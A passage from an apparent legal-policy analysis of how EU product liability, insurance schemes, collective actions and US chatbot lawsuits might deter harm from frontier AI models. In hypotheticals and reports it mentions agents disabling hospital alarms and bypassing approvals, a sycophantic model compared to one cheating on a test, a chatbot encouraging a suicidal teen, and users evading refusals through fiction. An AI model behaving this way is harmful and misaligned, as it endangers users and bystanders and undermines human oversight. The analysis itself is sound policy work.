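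The warning does not show how likely such an incident is, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But there is already some evidence that Anthropic's insurance cover is limited. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. After a disaster, those parties could compete with victims for the same money. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal", according to *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026).

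### Compulsory insurance

The directive does not require insurance, so a developer can sell a model in the EU uninsured, even if it could not pay for a single large accident. The lack of a requirement matters less for Anthropic than for a smaller company that builds a hospital product on Anthropic's model, although people harmed by the product could also sue Anthropic if the model was defective.

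Compulsory insurance would solve only part of the problem. A law requiring €1 billion of cover would give a developer with €20 billion no additional reason to prevent a €500 billion disaster. If the whole insurance industry could not provide €500 billion of cover, requiring that much would in effect ban any model subject to the rule. A government could set the amount according to what a model can do, so that a spelling checker needed less cover than a biology assistant. It would then have to decide which abilities are dangerous, as a safety regulator does.

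National insurance rules can also leave out victims in other countries. France required makers of medical devices to carry liability insurance, and Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that sold defective breast implants across Europe, had such a policy. The company went bankrupt, and its policy covered only women treated in France. A German patient challenged this restriction, but in 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent it. If a single country required frontier developers to carry insurance, its rule could likewise leave out victims abroad when an attack crossed borders.

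A national requirement to carry insurance might also conflict with Article 3, which bars stricter national rules on liability for defects. A government could argue that compulsory insurance affects a developer's ability to pay without changing what it owes. An EU-wide requirement would avoid this dispute and could protect victims in every member state.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power raises a similar problem, because a reactor accident can do more damage than the operator can pay for. Many European countries belong to the Paris Convention, which makes the operator strictly liable and protects its suppliers from victims' claims. Countries must set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million and require it to hold insurance or other financial security to cover that amount. Many of the same countries have also agreed to provide public money, bringing the total available to €1.5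 billion.

In the United States, if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner can therefore lose money through another's accident, which gives them a reason to watch one another's safety.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes using the nuclear model for frontier AI. Developers would be exclusively and strictly liable, up to a limit, for critical incidents, which include events that cause a catastrophe and events that easily could have. They would have to insure that liability. Because one company would be responsible, insurers would know whose safety to investigate. Trout expects them to model risks, monitor developers and press for stronger regulation.

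Limited liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a developer still has no reason to prevent losses beyond the limit. In a separate paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes requiring developers to buy government protection against disasters that private insurers cannot cover, for a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. A developer could then save money today by reducing the chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it. For example, if a model carried a one in 100,000 yearly chance of a €500 billion loss, the fee would be €5 million a year, and halving the risk would save €2.5 million a year.

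Nobody has seen such a disaster, so experts' estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Trout proposes surveying experts with a method that rewards honest and careful answers. This can reveal what they believe, but they could still be wrong. The government would also need enough money to pay.

Exclusive liability is also riskier for AI than for nuclear power, because a reactor operator controls its plant, while the hospital or factory using an AI agent decides what the agent may do there. If only the developer were liable, these customers would have less reason to install a check that the agent cannot bypass. The directive instead lets victims sue any liable company for the full amount, and Article 15 rules out a cap. An EU version of the nuclear model would therefore need a separate law, as nuclear accidents have separate conventions.

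Japanese law set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant owed after the 2011 disaster, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance cover for the site. Compensation eventually exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times the required cover. Victims received that much only because the state intervened, creating a public body to finance the payments and taking control of the company in 2012.

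### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a disaster happens. He would add punitive damages to awards for smaller harms that could have been much worse. The extra amount would reflect the risk of a disaster too large for the developer or its insurers to pay for.

Suppose an agent switches off the alarms on a hospital ward and injures one patient, who can claim €1 million. Suppose also that experts expect one €500 billion disaster for every 100,000 incidents like this. The developer could pay only €20 billion of that. Spreading the unpaid €480 billion over the 100,000 incidents adds €4.8 million to each award, so the developer would owe €5.8 million for the patient's injury. It would then have a reason to fix the fault, even though it could never pay for the disaster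 in full.

The extra damages depend on an estimate that nobody can check. They would be €48 million if the experts expected one disaster for every 10,000 incidents, and €480,000 if they expected one for every million. US appeal courts might also reduce or overturn large awards, because the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation.

Weil's approach works only if disasters and smaller harms have the same causes. An agent that bypasses approvals will probably cause minor accidents before it causes a major one, so courts would have many chances to make the developer pay. But a model that can help someone spread a virus might injure nobody until the first successful attack. Failed attempts would show the danger, but without an injury nobody could bring a claim.

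European product liability law does not allow these damages, because the directive compensates people only for harm they have suffered. The patient on the hospital ward can recover her own €1 million, but no one can claim for the thousands of people who might have died, because they suffered no harm. A member state that added punitive damages would be imposing a stricter rule than the directive allows.

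National law on other grounds is only slightly more open to damages that exceed the claimant's loss. Most European countries treat damages as compensation, and in 1992 Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of an American judgment. Ireland allows exemplary damages in some cases of serious misconduct, but these punish what the defendant did and do not charge it for the disasters it risked. A fee or fine paid to the state would not need to match the injured person's loss, but it would be a form of regulation.

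### National compensation schemes

If victims cannot collect because the liable companies are insolvent, Article 8(5) allows a member state to compensate them through an existing scheme for a particular sector or a new one. These schemes should preferably not use public money, but the article does not require any government to have one.

France has a fund for victims of terrorism, financed by a charge on property insurance policies. After a biological attack, the fund could compensate French families even if the developer were bankrupt, and could then try to recover the money from those responsible. But because policyholders pay for the fund, it gives a developer no reason to make its model safer.

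A fund that developers paid for could improve their incentives, depending on how it charged them. A developer could save money by reducing the risk if its contributions depended on its model's abilities and safeguards, as under Trout's government scheme, but not if every developer contributed the same percentage of its revenue. If the fund collected contributions only after a disaster, as the American nuclear fund does, each developer would have to help pay for its competitors' disasters. Developers would then have a reason to share what they knew about dangerous failures, although those still in business might struggle to pay if the disaster had also driven away their customers.

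## How claims reach court, and how long they take

A developer with enough money to pay damages still pays nothing until a claimant wins or settles. The law that governs the claim depends on when the model was released. The new European Parliament and Council directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they injure someone in 2030. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026.

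### Old models and updated ones

Someone injured by a chatbot released in November 2026 would have to argue that software was a product under the old rules, and could not rely on the new presumptions. This problem will fade quickly for models that run only on their developers' servers. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so few people will still be using a 2026 model in 2028. Copies that people downloaded before the cut-off may circulate for much longer.

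A developer can also keep a chatbot's name and change the software behind it. A newly trained model that first appears in 2027 is very probably a new product, or at least a new component of an old one, while a small correction to a filter probably is neither. Changes between these two are harder to classify, such as when a text-only assistant released in October 2026 gains the ability in February 2027 to run commands on users' computers. That looks like a substantial modification because it changes the assistant's purpose and creates a new hazard. Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as supplied when it is modified, whether the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continued learning. On that view, the new directive covers the upgraded assistant.

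The developer could answer that Article 17 mentions substantial modification when it sets the start of the ten-year period for claims, while Article 2 does not mention it when it sets the date of application. The recital makes this the weaker reading. The developer would have a better argument if it had already foreseen the upgrade in its original risk assessment, because the change may then not count as substantial.

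It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a single "product". Under the EU's general guide to product rules, each individual item has its own date of placing on the market, so two identical chargers can have different dates. A person who opened an account in March 2027 could argue that her access to a 2026 model was a new supply. The developer would reply that it runs one model and supplied it once. No court has decided the question.

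### Which countries have passed the law

EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the date. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more countries had drafts by late summer. France, Ireland and five others had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

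Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

When a country is late in transposing the directive into national law, victims there have less protection. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the Court of Justice held that a private person cannot rely on an untransposed directive against another private party. Judges must read existing national law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of the national law allows. A Spanish judge could perhaps read "product" to include software, but would struggle to find a presumption of defect in a law that contains none. The victim might then claim damages from the Spanish state for its delay, under the Court's *Francovich* judgment of 1991, but taxpayers would bear that cost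 instead of the developer.

National laws will also differ where the directive allows it, and perhaps where it does not. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) note in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Finland's draft omits the development-risk defence, while Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands keep it. If no known test could reveal an agent's dangerous tendency, its developer might therefore owe compensation to a Finnish family but not to a German one. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, though the law firm Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

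### Time limits

An injured person has three years to start proceedings. The period begins when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that may be liable. If her husband died in a biological attack, the period might begin only when the police publish the attacker's conversations with a chatbot.

A second time limit applies regardless of what the claimant knows. Unless she has already sued, her right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The Commission had proposed 15 years for such injuries and the Council 20, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. The 1985 directive had no extension for them.

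The exception applies only when the injury itself is slow to appear. Suppose a coding agent released in 2027 leaves a hidden flaw in a hospital's software, and the flaw kills a patient in 2038. The flaw lay dormant for eleven years, but the injury was immediate, so the family has no claim against the agent's developer under the directive. The same limit would also bar claims by the victims of an attacker who, in 2038, used a model he had downloaded when it was released in 2027.

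### How often people used the 1985 directive

The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the old directive found at least 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year across the EU, fewer than two per country. The true number is higher, because many countries do not publish lower-court judgments and private settlements may leave no record. Of the disputes in the study behind the evaluation, 46% ended in direct negotiation and 32% in court. Most of the rest went to mediation or similar procedures. Of the claims that were rejected, 53% failed because the victim could not prove the defect or its link to the damage.

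In the mid-1980s, the American makers of a single childhood vaccine faced more than four times as many lawsuits a year. A European developer who read the Commission's evaluation in 2018 would have had little reason to fear product liability.

The new directive should increase the number of claims. Freeman and colleagues expect this because of its wider scope, its presumptions and the end of the €500 threshold for property damage. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), also predicts more willingness to sue, though the chambers represent the businesses that would have to pay. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. A lawyer in Portugal could then learn that a Danish court had found the same model defective. Settlements will not appear in the database, so a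 developer that fears similar claims has a reason to settle early.

### What one claim costs

Most European countries make the loser pay at least part of the winner's legal costs. In Germany, court and lawyers' fees depend on the amount in dispute. For a claim of €500,000, the losing side owes roughly €35,000 to €40,000 at first instance, not counting expert fees. German lawyers can work for a share of the winnings only in limited circumstances, so a family without legal insurance bears most of this risk.

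Expert evidence adds time and cost. German and French courts usually appoint their own experts, and the claimant often has to advance the fee. Experts on frontier models are harder to find than engineers who can examine a burnt charger, because few people can explain why a model complied with a request it had first refused, and many of those who can have worked for one of the developers.

The French vaccine case that led to the Court of Justice's 2017 ruling on proof shows how long a claim can take. The patient fell ill in 1999 and sued in 2006. He died in 2011, and his family continued the case. The Court of Justice answered the French judges' questions in June 2017, and France's highest court rejected the claim that October, eleven years after the suit began.

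The first claims over frontier models are also likely to need rulings from the Court of Justice, because the directive leaves open whether a chatbot's answer is a product and whether testing a model puts it into service. The Court takes about a year and a half to answer each set of questions from a national court, and the national case normally stops while it waits.

### Collective claims and the people who fund them

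The Representative Actions Directive, (EU) 2020/1828, lets victims share these costs. Since June 2023, approved organisations such as consumer associations have been able to sue on behalf of many consumers, for compensation or for an order to stop an unlawful practice. The list of laws it covers includes the 1985 directive, and under the new product liability directive, references to the 1985 directive now count as references to the new one.

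The EU's Representative Actions Directive is an imperfect fit for severe harm because it protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A chatbot user who loses family photos is clearly a consumer, but a nurse who catches an engineered virus at work may not be. A developer would probably dispute whether a bystander who never bought anything from it is a consumer. National law may be broader. The Dutch law on collective actions, in force since 2020, allows almost any kind of civil claim and includes every affected Dutch resident who does not opt out.

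Experience so far is mixed:

- In the Netherlands, three foundations sued TikTok in 2021 over its treatment of children's data. The Amsterdam court decided in November 2022 that it had jurisdiction. In January 2024 it was still dealing with which foundations could proceed and how outside investors were paying for them.
- In France, a parliamentary report counted only 21 group actions between 2014 and 2020, none of which had yet established a company's liability. Families harmed by the epilepsy drug Depakine brought one against its maker, Sanofi, in 2017 and won a first ruling in January 2022. France broadened its rules in 2025.
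- In Germany, a consumer association sued Volkswagen in November 2018 over software that cheated emissions tests. The company settled in February 2020 for up to €830 million.

The Volkswagen case shows that a collective claim can move fast, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. The cars were nearly identical, the company had already admitted using the software, and each owner had lost only money. Courts have to assess deaths and injuries individually, and Germany's 2023 law on collective compensation requires the consumers' claims to be essentially alike. An association could still ask a court to decide for all claimants whether a model was defective, and leave the amounts of compensation for later.

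Litigation funders are investors who pay the costs of a case in return for part of the award. German law bars a collective compensation claim if the funder would receive more than 10%. Suppose the German families' €600 million claim after the pathogen attack has a 30% chance of winning, and a funder would have to spend €8 million at the outset. The funder can expect 10% of €600 million multiplied by 0.3, or €18 million. Suppose it also wants a return of 20% a year to compensate for the risk of tying up its money. If the €18 million arrives in four years, it is worth €8.7 million today, so the funder invests. If it arrives in eight years, it is worth €4.2 million, and the funder refuses. Delay can therefore prevent a claim altogether, which lowers q as well as d in the formula for expected liability.

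Claims for smaller losses are harder to fund. If 100,000 people each lost files worth €300, the whole claim would come to €30 million. The funder would receive at most €3 million and would have to pay for much the same experts out of that share.

### The PIP breast implants

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the bankrupt French company whose insurance covered only women treated in France, shows how long claims over a mass injury in Europe can take. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and some of them ruptured or leaked. More than 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants.

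French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. The regulator stopped sales, and the company went into liquidation the same month. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in December 2013, but nobody could get compensation on the necessary scale from him or the company.

Many of the women therefore sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system. They had to prove fault, because TÜV had not made the implants. In November 2013, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay an advance of €3,000 to each of about 1,600 women. An appeal court reversed that judgment in July 2015, so women who had received the money could be asked to repay it. In January 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €60 million in advances to 20,000 other women. France's highest court overturned the 2015 reversal in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris court of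 appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. That was eleven years after the fraud was discovered and twenty years after PIP began to use the silicone.

The result also depended on the country. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a certifier, then dismissed her claim in June 2017.

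A claim against a large AI developer should avoid one cause of this delay. The women spent years trying to make a certifier pay because the manufacturer had no money, whereas Anthropic or Google could pay for many disasters. The victims also wouldn't have to prove fault. But the defect was easier to prove in the PIP case, because inspectors could open an implant and find the wrong silicone. Experts may honestly disagree for years about whether a model's safeguards were weak enough to be a defect.

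### Suing a developer outside the EU

The EU's Brussels Ia regulation on jurisdiction lets a victim sue a company based in one member state in the courts of another member state where the damage occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with European consumers through Irish subsidiaries, so a family harmed in Germany could sue the Irish company there and enforce the judgment in Ireland without a separate procedure. The family could argue that the subsidiary is liable as the importer because it brings an American model onto the EU market. However, the subsidiary may hold only a small part of the group's money.

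Brussels Ia mostly leaves jurisdiction over a parent company based outside the EU, such as in California or Hangzhou, to national law. German courts accept claims over wrongs whose effects occur in Germany, and French law lets people who live in France sue a foreign company in French courts. Consumers who bought a subscription can generally sue in their home courts under Brussels Ia, but that rule does not help people killed in an attack who had no contract with the company.

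A separate regulation, Rome II, determines which country's law the court applies. Under Article 5, it is normally the law of the country where the victim lived, if the developer marketed the product there. If not, it is the law of the country where the victim acquired the product or, failing that, where the damage occurred, again if the developer marketed the product there. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales in that country can rely on the law of its own country. France, Spain and the Netherlands, among others, apply an older Hague convention, which usually leads to the same law for people injured in the country where they live.

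If a chatbot were on sale across Europe, each family would therefore sue under the law of its own country. A single attack could lead to claims under the laws of Germany, which has finished its legislation, Spain, which has not, and Finland, which does not allow the development-risk defence. If the developer of a Chinese model had only posted it online, the parties might first have to argue about whether anyone had marketed it in Europe.

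If the family wins in Europe, it still needs a court abroad to recognise the judgment before it can collect money held there. The United States has no treaty with the EU on recognising judgments in such cases, so the family would need to file a second lawsuit in an American state. California's courts must generally recognise a final foreign judgment for compensation, but the developer can object that the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or that the proceedings were unfair. Chinese courts require a treaty or reciprocity to recognise a foreign judgment. France, Italy and Spain have treaties with China that cover civil judgments, but Germany does not.

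Claimants can recover money more quickly if the developer does business in Europe. A court can seize the company's bank accounts and servers there, as well as payments its EU customers owe it. A developer that wants to keep those customers also has good reason to pay without contesting enforcement. A developer that only publishes free models may own nothing in Europe that a court could seize.

### What delay does to deterrence

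At a discount rate of 8% a year, €1 million due in ten years is worth €463,000 to a developer today. Interest on damages can reduce this effect. German courts add simple interest from the start of the lawsuit, recently at about 6% a year, while in France interest normally starts only with the judgment. The table assumes that the victim sues one year after the harm.

| Years from harm to payment | Value today of €1 million, no interest | With 6% interest from the lawsuit |
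|---|---|---|
| 2 | €857,000 | €909,000 |
| 5 | €681,000 | €844,000 |
| 10 | €463,000 | €713,000 |
| 15 | €315,000 | €580,000 |

Delay seriously weakens the incentive, but even in the worst row it does so less than the losses that victims cannot claim. A developer short of cash may discount future payments much more heavily. At 25% a year, the payment due in ten years would be worth only about €107,000 today.

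The arithmetic doesn't account for how quickly the product changes. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a judgment after ten years concerns a design twenty generations old. The engineers who chose its safeguards may have left, and the judge's findings may be of little relevance to a system that works differently. In Shavell's model this does not matter, because a company that correctly predicts what it will owe takes care before anyone is hurt. But companies learn to predict this from earlier judgments, and there are no earlier judgments on frontier models.

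Defenders of liability can reply that a lawsuit affects a company long before the company pays damages. A court may order it to disclose its safety tests once the claim is plausible, and insurers may raise their prices at the next renewal. International accounting rules require a company to record a provision as soon as it will more likely than not have to pay and can estimate the amount reliably. American rules are similar, and investors can react before the company records a provision.

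Bayer's experience supports this reply. In August 2018, a California jury ordered Monsanto, which Bayer had just bought, to pay $289 million to a groundskeeper with cancer who had used its weedkiller Roundup. Bayer's shares fell by more than 10% on the next trading day, although an appeals court later cut the award to about $20.5 million. In 2021, Bayer announced that from 2023 it would replace glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, in products for American home gardeners. It said it was doing this to manage litigation risk, not because of safety concerns.

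Most of that jury's award was punitive damages, which European product liability does not allow. Thousands of other Roundup users were already suing, so investors could see that the verdict might be repeated many times. They would have less evidence of this after the first claim of a new kind, and a developer whose lawyers thought the outcome uncertain would not have to record a provision in its accounts. The planned change to the product was also five years after the verdict. That is quick for a weedkiller, but a model replaced every six months would go through ten generations in that time.

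Even this early pressure starts only after someone is hurt, so it could lead a developer to improve a chatbot after the first injuries but would come too late to prevent a first epidemic.

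## Lawsuits over everyday injuries and what they change in AI models

No court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot, so the best evidence of how developers respond to injury claims comes from the United States, where families have sued chatbot companies since 2024.

### The American lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after one of its chatbots allegedly encouraged him to. She also sued Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to Google. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she argued that the defendants were strictly liable because they had failed to prevent harm to minors from foreseeable use. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle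 Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that a federal judge accepted in 2025 that a chatbot app can be a product, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas expressed in its conversations.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death.

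Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide plans and helped him carry them out. They also allege, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

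OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

Other families describe the defect more broadly, blaming a memory that stores intimate details, a manner that imitates human empathy, excessive agreement with the user, and features that prolong conversations. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve cases, including the Raines' case over the family's objection, and suspended them all until a new judge took over. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the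 company responsible.

Most of these suits concern an injury to one user. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes one in which a man claims that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs.

A few suits concern people whom a user attacked. Daily Journal (2026) describes two cases about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, with one case over each death. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it could not have known what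 the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Legally, these suits are the closest parallel to a suit over a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help, although far fewer people died.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. The main charge in those eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida also claims strict liability. It argues in its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design and that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test much like the directive's.

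Florida can also ask for civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. If a court counted 100,000 teenagers' accounts as separate violations, the penalties could reach $1 billion without proof that any particular teenager was hurt. The directive has no such penalties, so what a developer owes under it depends on how many people are injured and how badly.

### How much the lawsuits changed

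Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their products since the first lawsuit. The table lists the main changes alongside the lawsuits and other pressure the companies faced.

| Date | Change | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI introduces stricter settings for minors and expands its suicide-prevention messages | Garcia, the same week | National press coverage |
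| December 2024 | Character.AI announces parental controls | Two Texas families, the same week | Investigation by the Texas attorney general |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model | No death claim yet | Users' complaints and press coverage |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine, a month earlier | Federal inquiry and Senate hearing |
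| October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors | Garcia and others pending | Federal inquiry, new California law and Senate bill |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens of private suits, and Florida's | Meta's child-safety settlement with US states, the same month |

Several changes followed a lawsuit within days or weeks, long before any court could have ordered the company to pay. If the lawsuits caused these changes, they did so through publicity or the fear of future damages. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI said it had planned to wait for its next major update but published sooner because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis.

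However, companies also made changes without a death claim against them. OpenAI withdrew the overly agreeable model after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, the company introduced reminders to take a break. Later that month, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss suicide and self-harm with teenagers, after Reuters revealed its internal chatbot rules and a US senator opened an inquiry.

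Character.AI's ban on minors is perhaps the most drastic change, since the company gave up part of its business. TechCrunch's *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases* dates the ban to October 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending. In its announcement, Character.AI referred to news reports and questions from regulators. Such explanations are weak evidence of motive, because a company has little reason to say that a lawsuit prompted a change. California's courts also let claimants use later safety improvements as evidence in strict liability cases, so a defendant there has to explain new safeguards carefully. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about catastrophic losses, but a warning about liability does not show that liability led to any particular safeguard.

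In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected her from one user but did not change the model.

The lawsuits and the other pressures also reinforced one another. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, and the conversations they had filed in court gave journalists and legislators specific examples. The suits most plausibly sped up changes that publicity and political pressure were also driving, much as Graham found for car safety. These dates don't show how much of the change was due to liability.

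State lawsuits may have a stronger effect because they involve more money. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts Meta's settlement at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the eight states by pointing to its existing parental controls and break reminders. Those safeguards now help OpenAI in court, regardless of why it built them.

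### A suicide under the directive

Suppose a 16-year-old in Cologne starts using a chatbot for schoolwork and then talks to it about his despair almost every night for seven months. The chatbot often gives him a helpline number, but it also tells him that his family could never understand him, and it eventually stops objecting when he talks about ending his life. After his death, his parents find the conversations and sue the developer, which released the model in 2027.

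The directive covers his death. It also covers psychological harm he suffered before he died, if a doctor had diagnosed a condition such as depression. His parents can inherit that claim where German law allows it. Emotional dependence on the chatbot would not be enough on its own, nor would the "cognitive decline" Florida describes in its complaint.

To prove a defect, the parents could point to the chatbot's agreement with his darkest thoughts and its failure to respond differently as the danger grew. The developer would cite the helpline messages to show that its safeguard worked, and the parents would reply that the software had detected the danger dozens of times and then carried on with the conversation. If the developer had sold the model as a version for teenagers, the court would also have to consider their particular needs.

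The development-risk defence would be hard to use. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A developer that released a model in 2027 could not plausibly claim that nobody knew of the problem.

Causation would be harder to prove, because the boy might have died anyway. The formula used for the pathogen attack also applies here. Suppose people with his history had a 5% chance of dying during those months with the defective chatbot and a 2% chance with a safe one. The probability that the defect caused his death is then 1 − 2/5, or 60%. If the risk with a safe chatbot was 4%, the probability is only 20%. In its reply to the Raines, OpenAI in effect argues that the risk was already high.

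Statistics about chatbot users cannot establish whether a chatbot caused a particular suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot told them, so a person's use of ChatGPT before a suicide is weak evidence that it caused the death. The conversations are better evidence, especially if they show that the chatbot discouraged him when he had doubts or wanted to tell his mother.

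Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault also contributed to the damage. The developer might argue that the boy lied about his age, or got past a refusal by pretending he was writing a story. OpenAI has made a similar misuse argument in the Raine case. A German court would ask whether a boy of his age and state of mind could understand that he was acting wrongly. A French court can find even a young child at fault, so it could award a different amount on the same facts. An adult who deliberately bypassed several safeguards would have a weaker claim in either country.

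If the parents had never turned on the parental controls, the developer would probably ask the court to reduce their award for bereavement. But their omission should not reduce the boy's own claim, which they inherited, because a child is not responsible for his parents' conduct.

Even if the parents won everything, the award could be small. A German court might award them €30,000 in total for their grief, and a funeral might cost €8,000. Assuming the same 30% chance of success and four-year delay as for an injury to one user, the developer's expected payment is about €8,400. A €10 million safeguard would have to prevent about 1,200 such deaths to save the developer as much as it cost. Claims for the parents' own psychological illness could raise the award, and a survivor who needed lifelong care could claim far more.

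The claim that the directive mainly affects routine injuries is right about who will probably sue, but it overstates how well compensation alone protects those people. American families can ask a jury for punitive damages, and American states can seek penalties. A European developer would worry mostly about publicity from a lawsuit or about a large number of claims.

### Whether safer chatbots also prevent disasters

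Safeguards against everyday injuries could still reduce severe risk if the same systems help prevent severe harm. Monitoring is the most likely example. To notice that a teenager is becoming suicidal, a developer needs software that scans conversations over time and staff who review its alerts. The same software could flag a user who spends four months asking about a virus.

When safeguards share a monitoring system, each additional one costs less. Suppose the basic system costs €40 million, and a detector for one kind of danger costs another €5 million. If a biology detector would reduce the developer's expected liability by €8 million, it would not justify spending €45 million on the system and detector together. But if the developer has already built the system because of suicide claims, it can add the detector for €5 million, for an expected net saving of €3 million.

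OpenAI already uses monitoring for more than one kind of harm. In August 2025, it said that human reviewers examined conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might report imminent threats to the police. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without informing the police. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI promised to refer more such cases. Its monitoring had found a dangerous person, but its rules for informing the police were too narrow. Lawsuits over shootings give developers a reason to correct such rules, and the corrected rules could also help against a biological attack.

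Everyday injuries can also reveal weaknesses that matter for larger harms. Safeguards that weaken during a long conversation fail to protect a suicidal teenager, and they may also fail to stop an attacker who keeps asking. Excessive agreement is similarly relevant to misalignment. GPT-4o became too agreeable partly because OpenAI had trained it to earn users' approval, and a model that earns approval in the wrong way resembles an agent that cheats on a test.

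Release reviews may be the most general benefit. Florida alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review, and that the company could have made ChatGPT safer by listening to its own scientists and keeping its safety teams. Reviewers who can delay a model because it encourages delusions could also delay one that helps with pathogens. The records they keep for a court would also show who knew of a danger and who approved the release.

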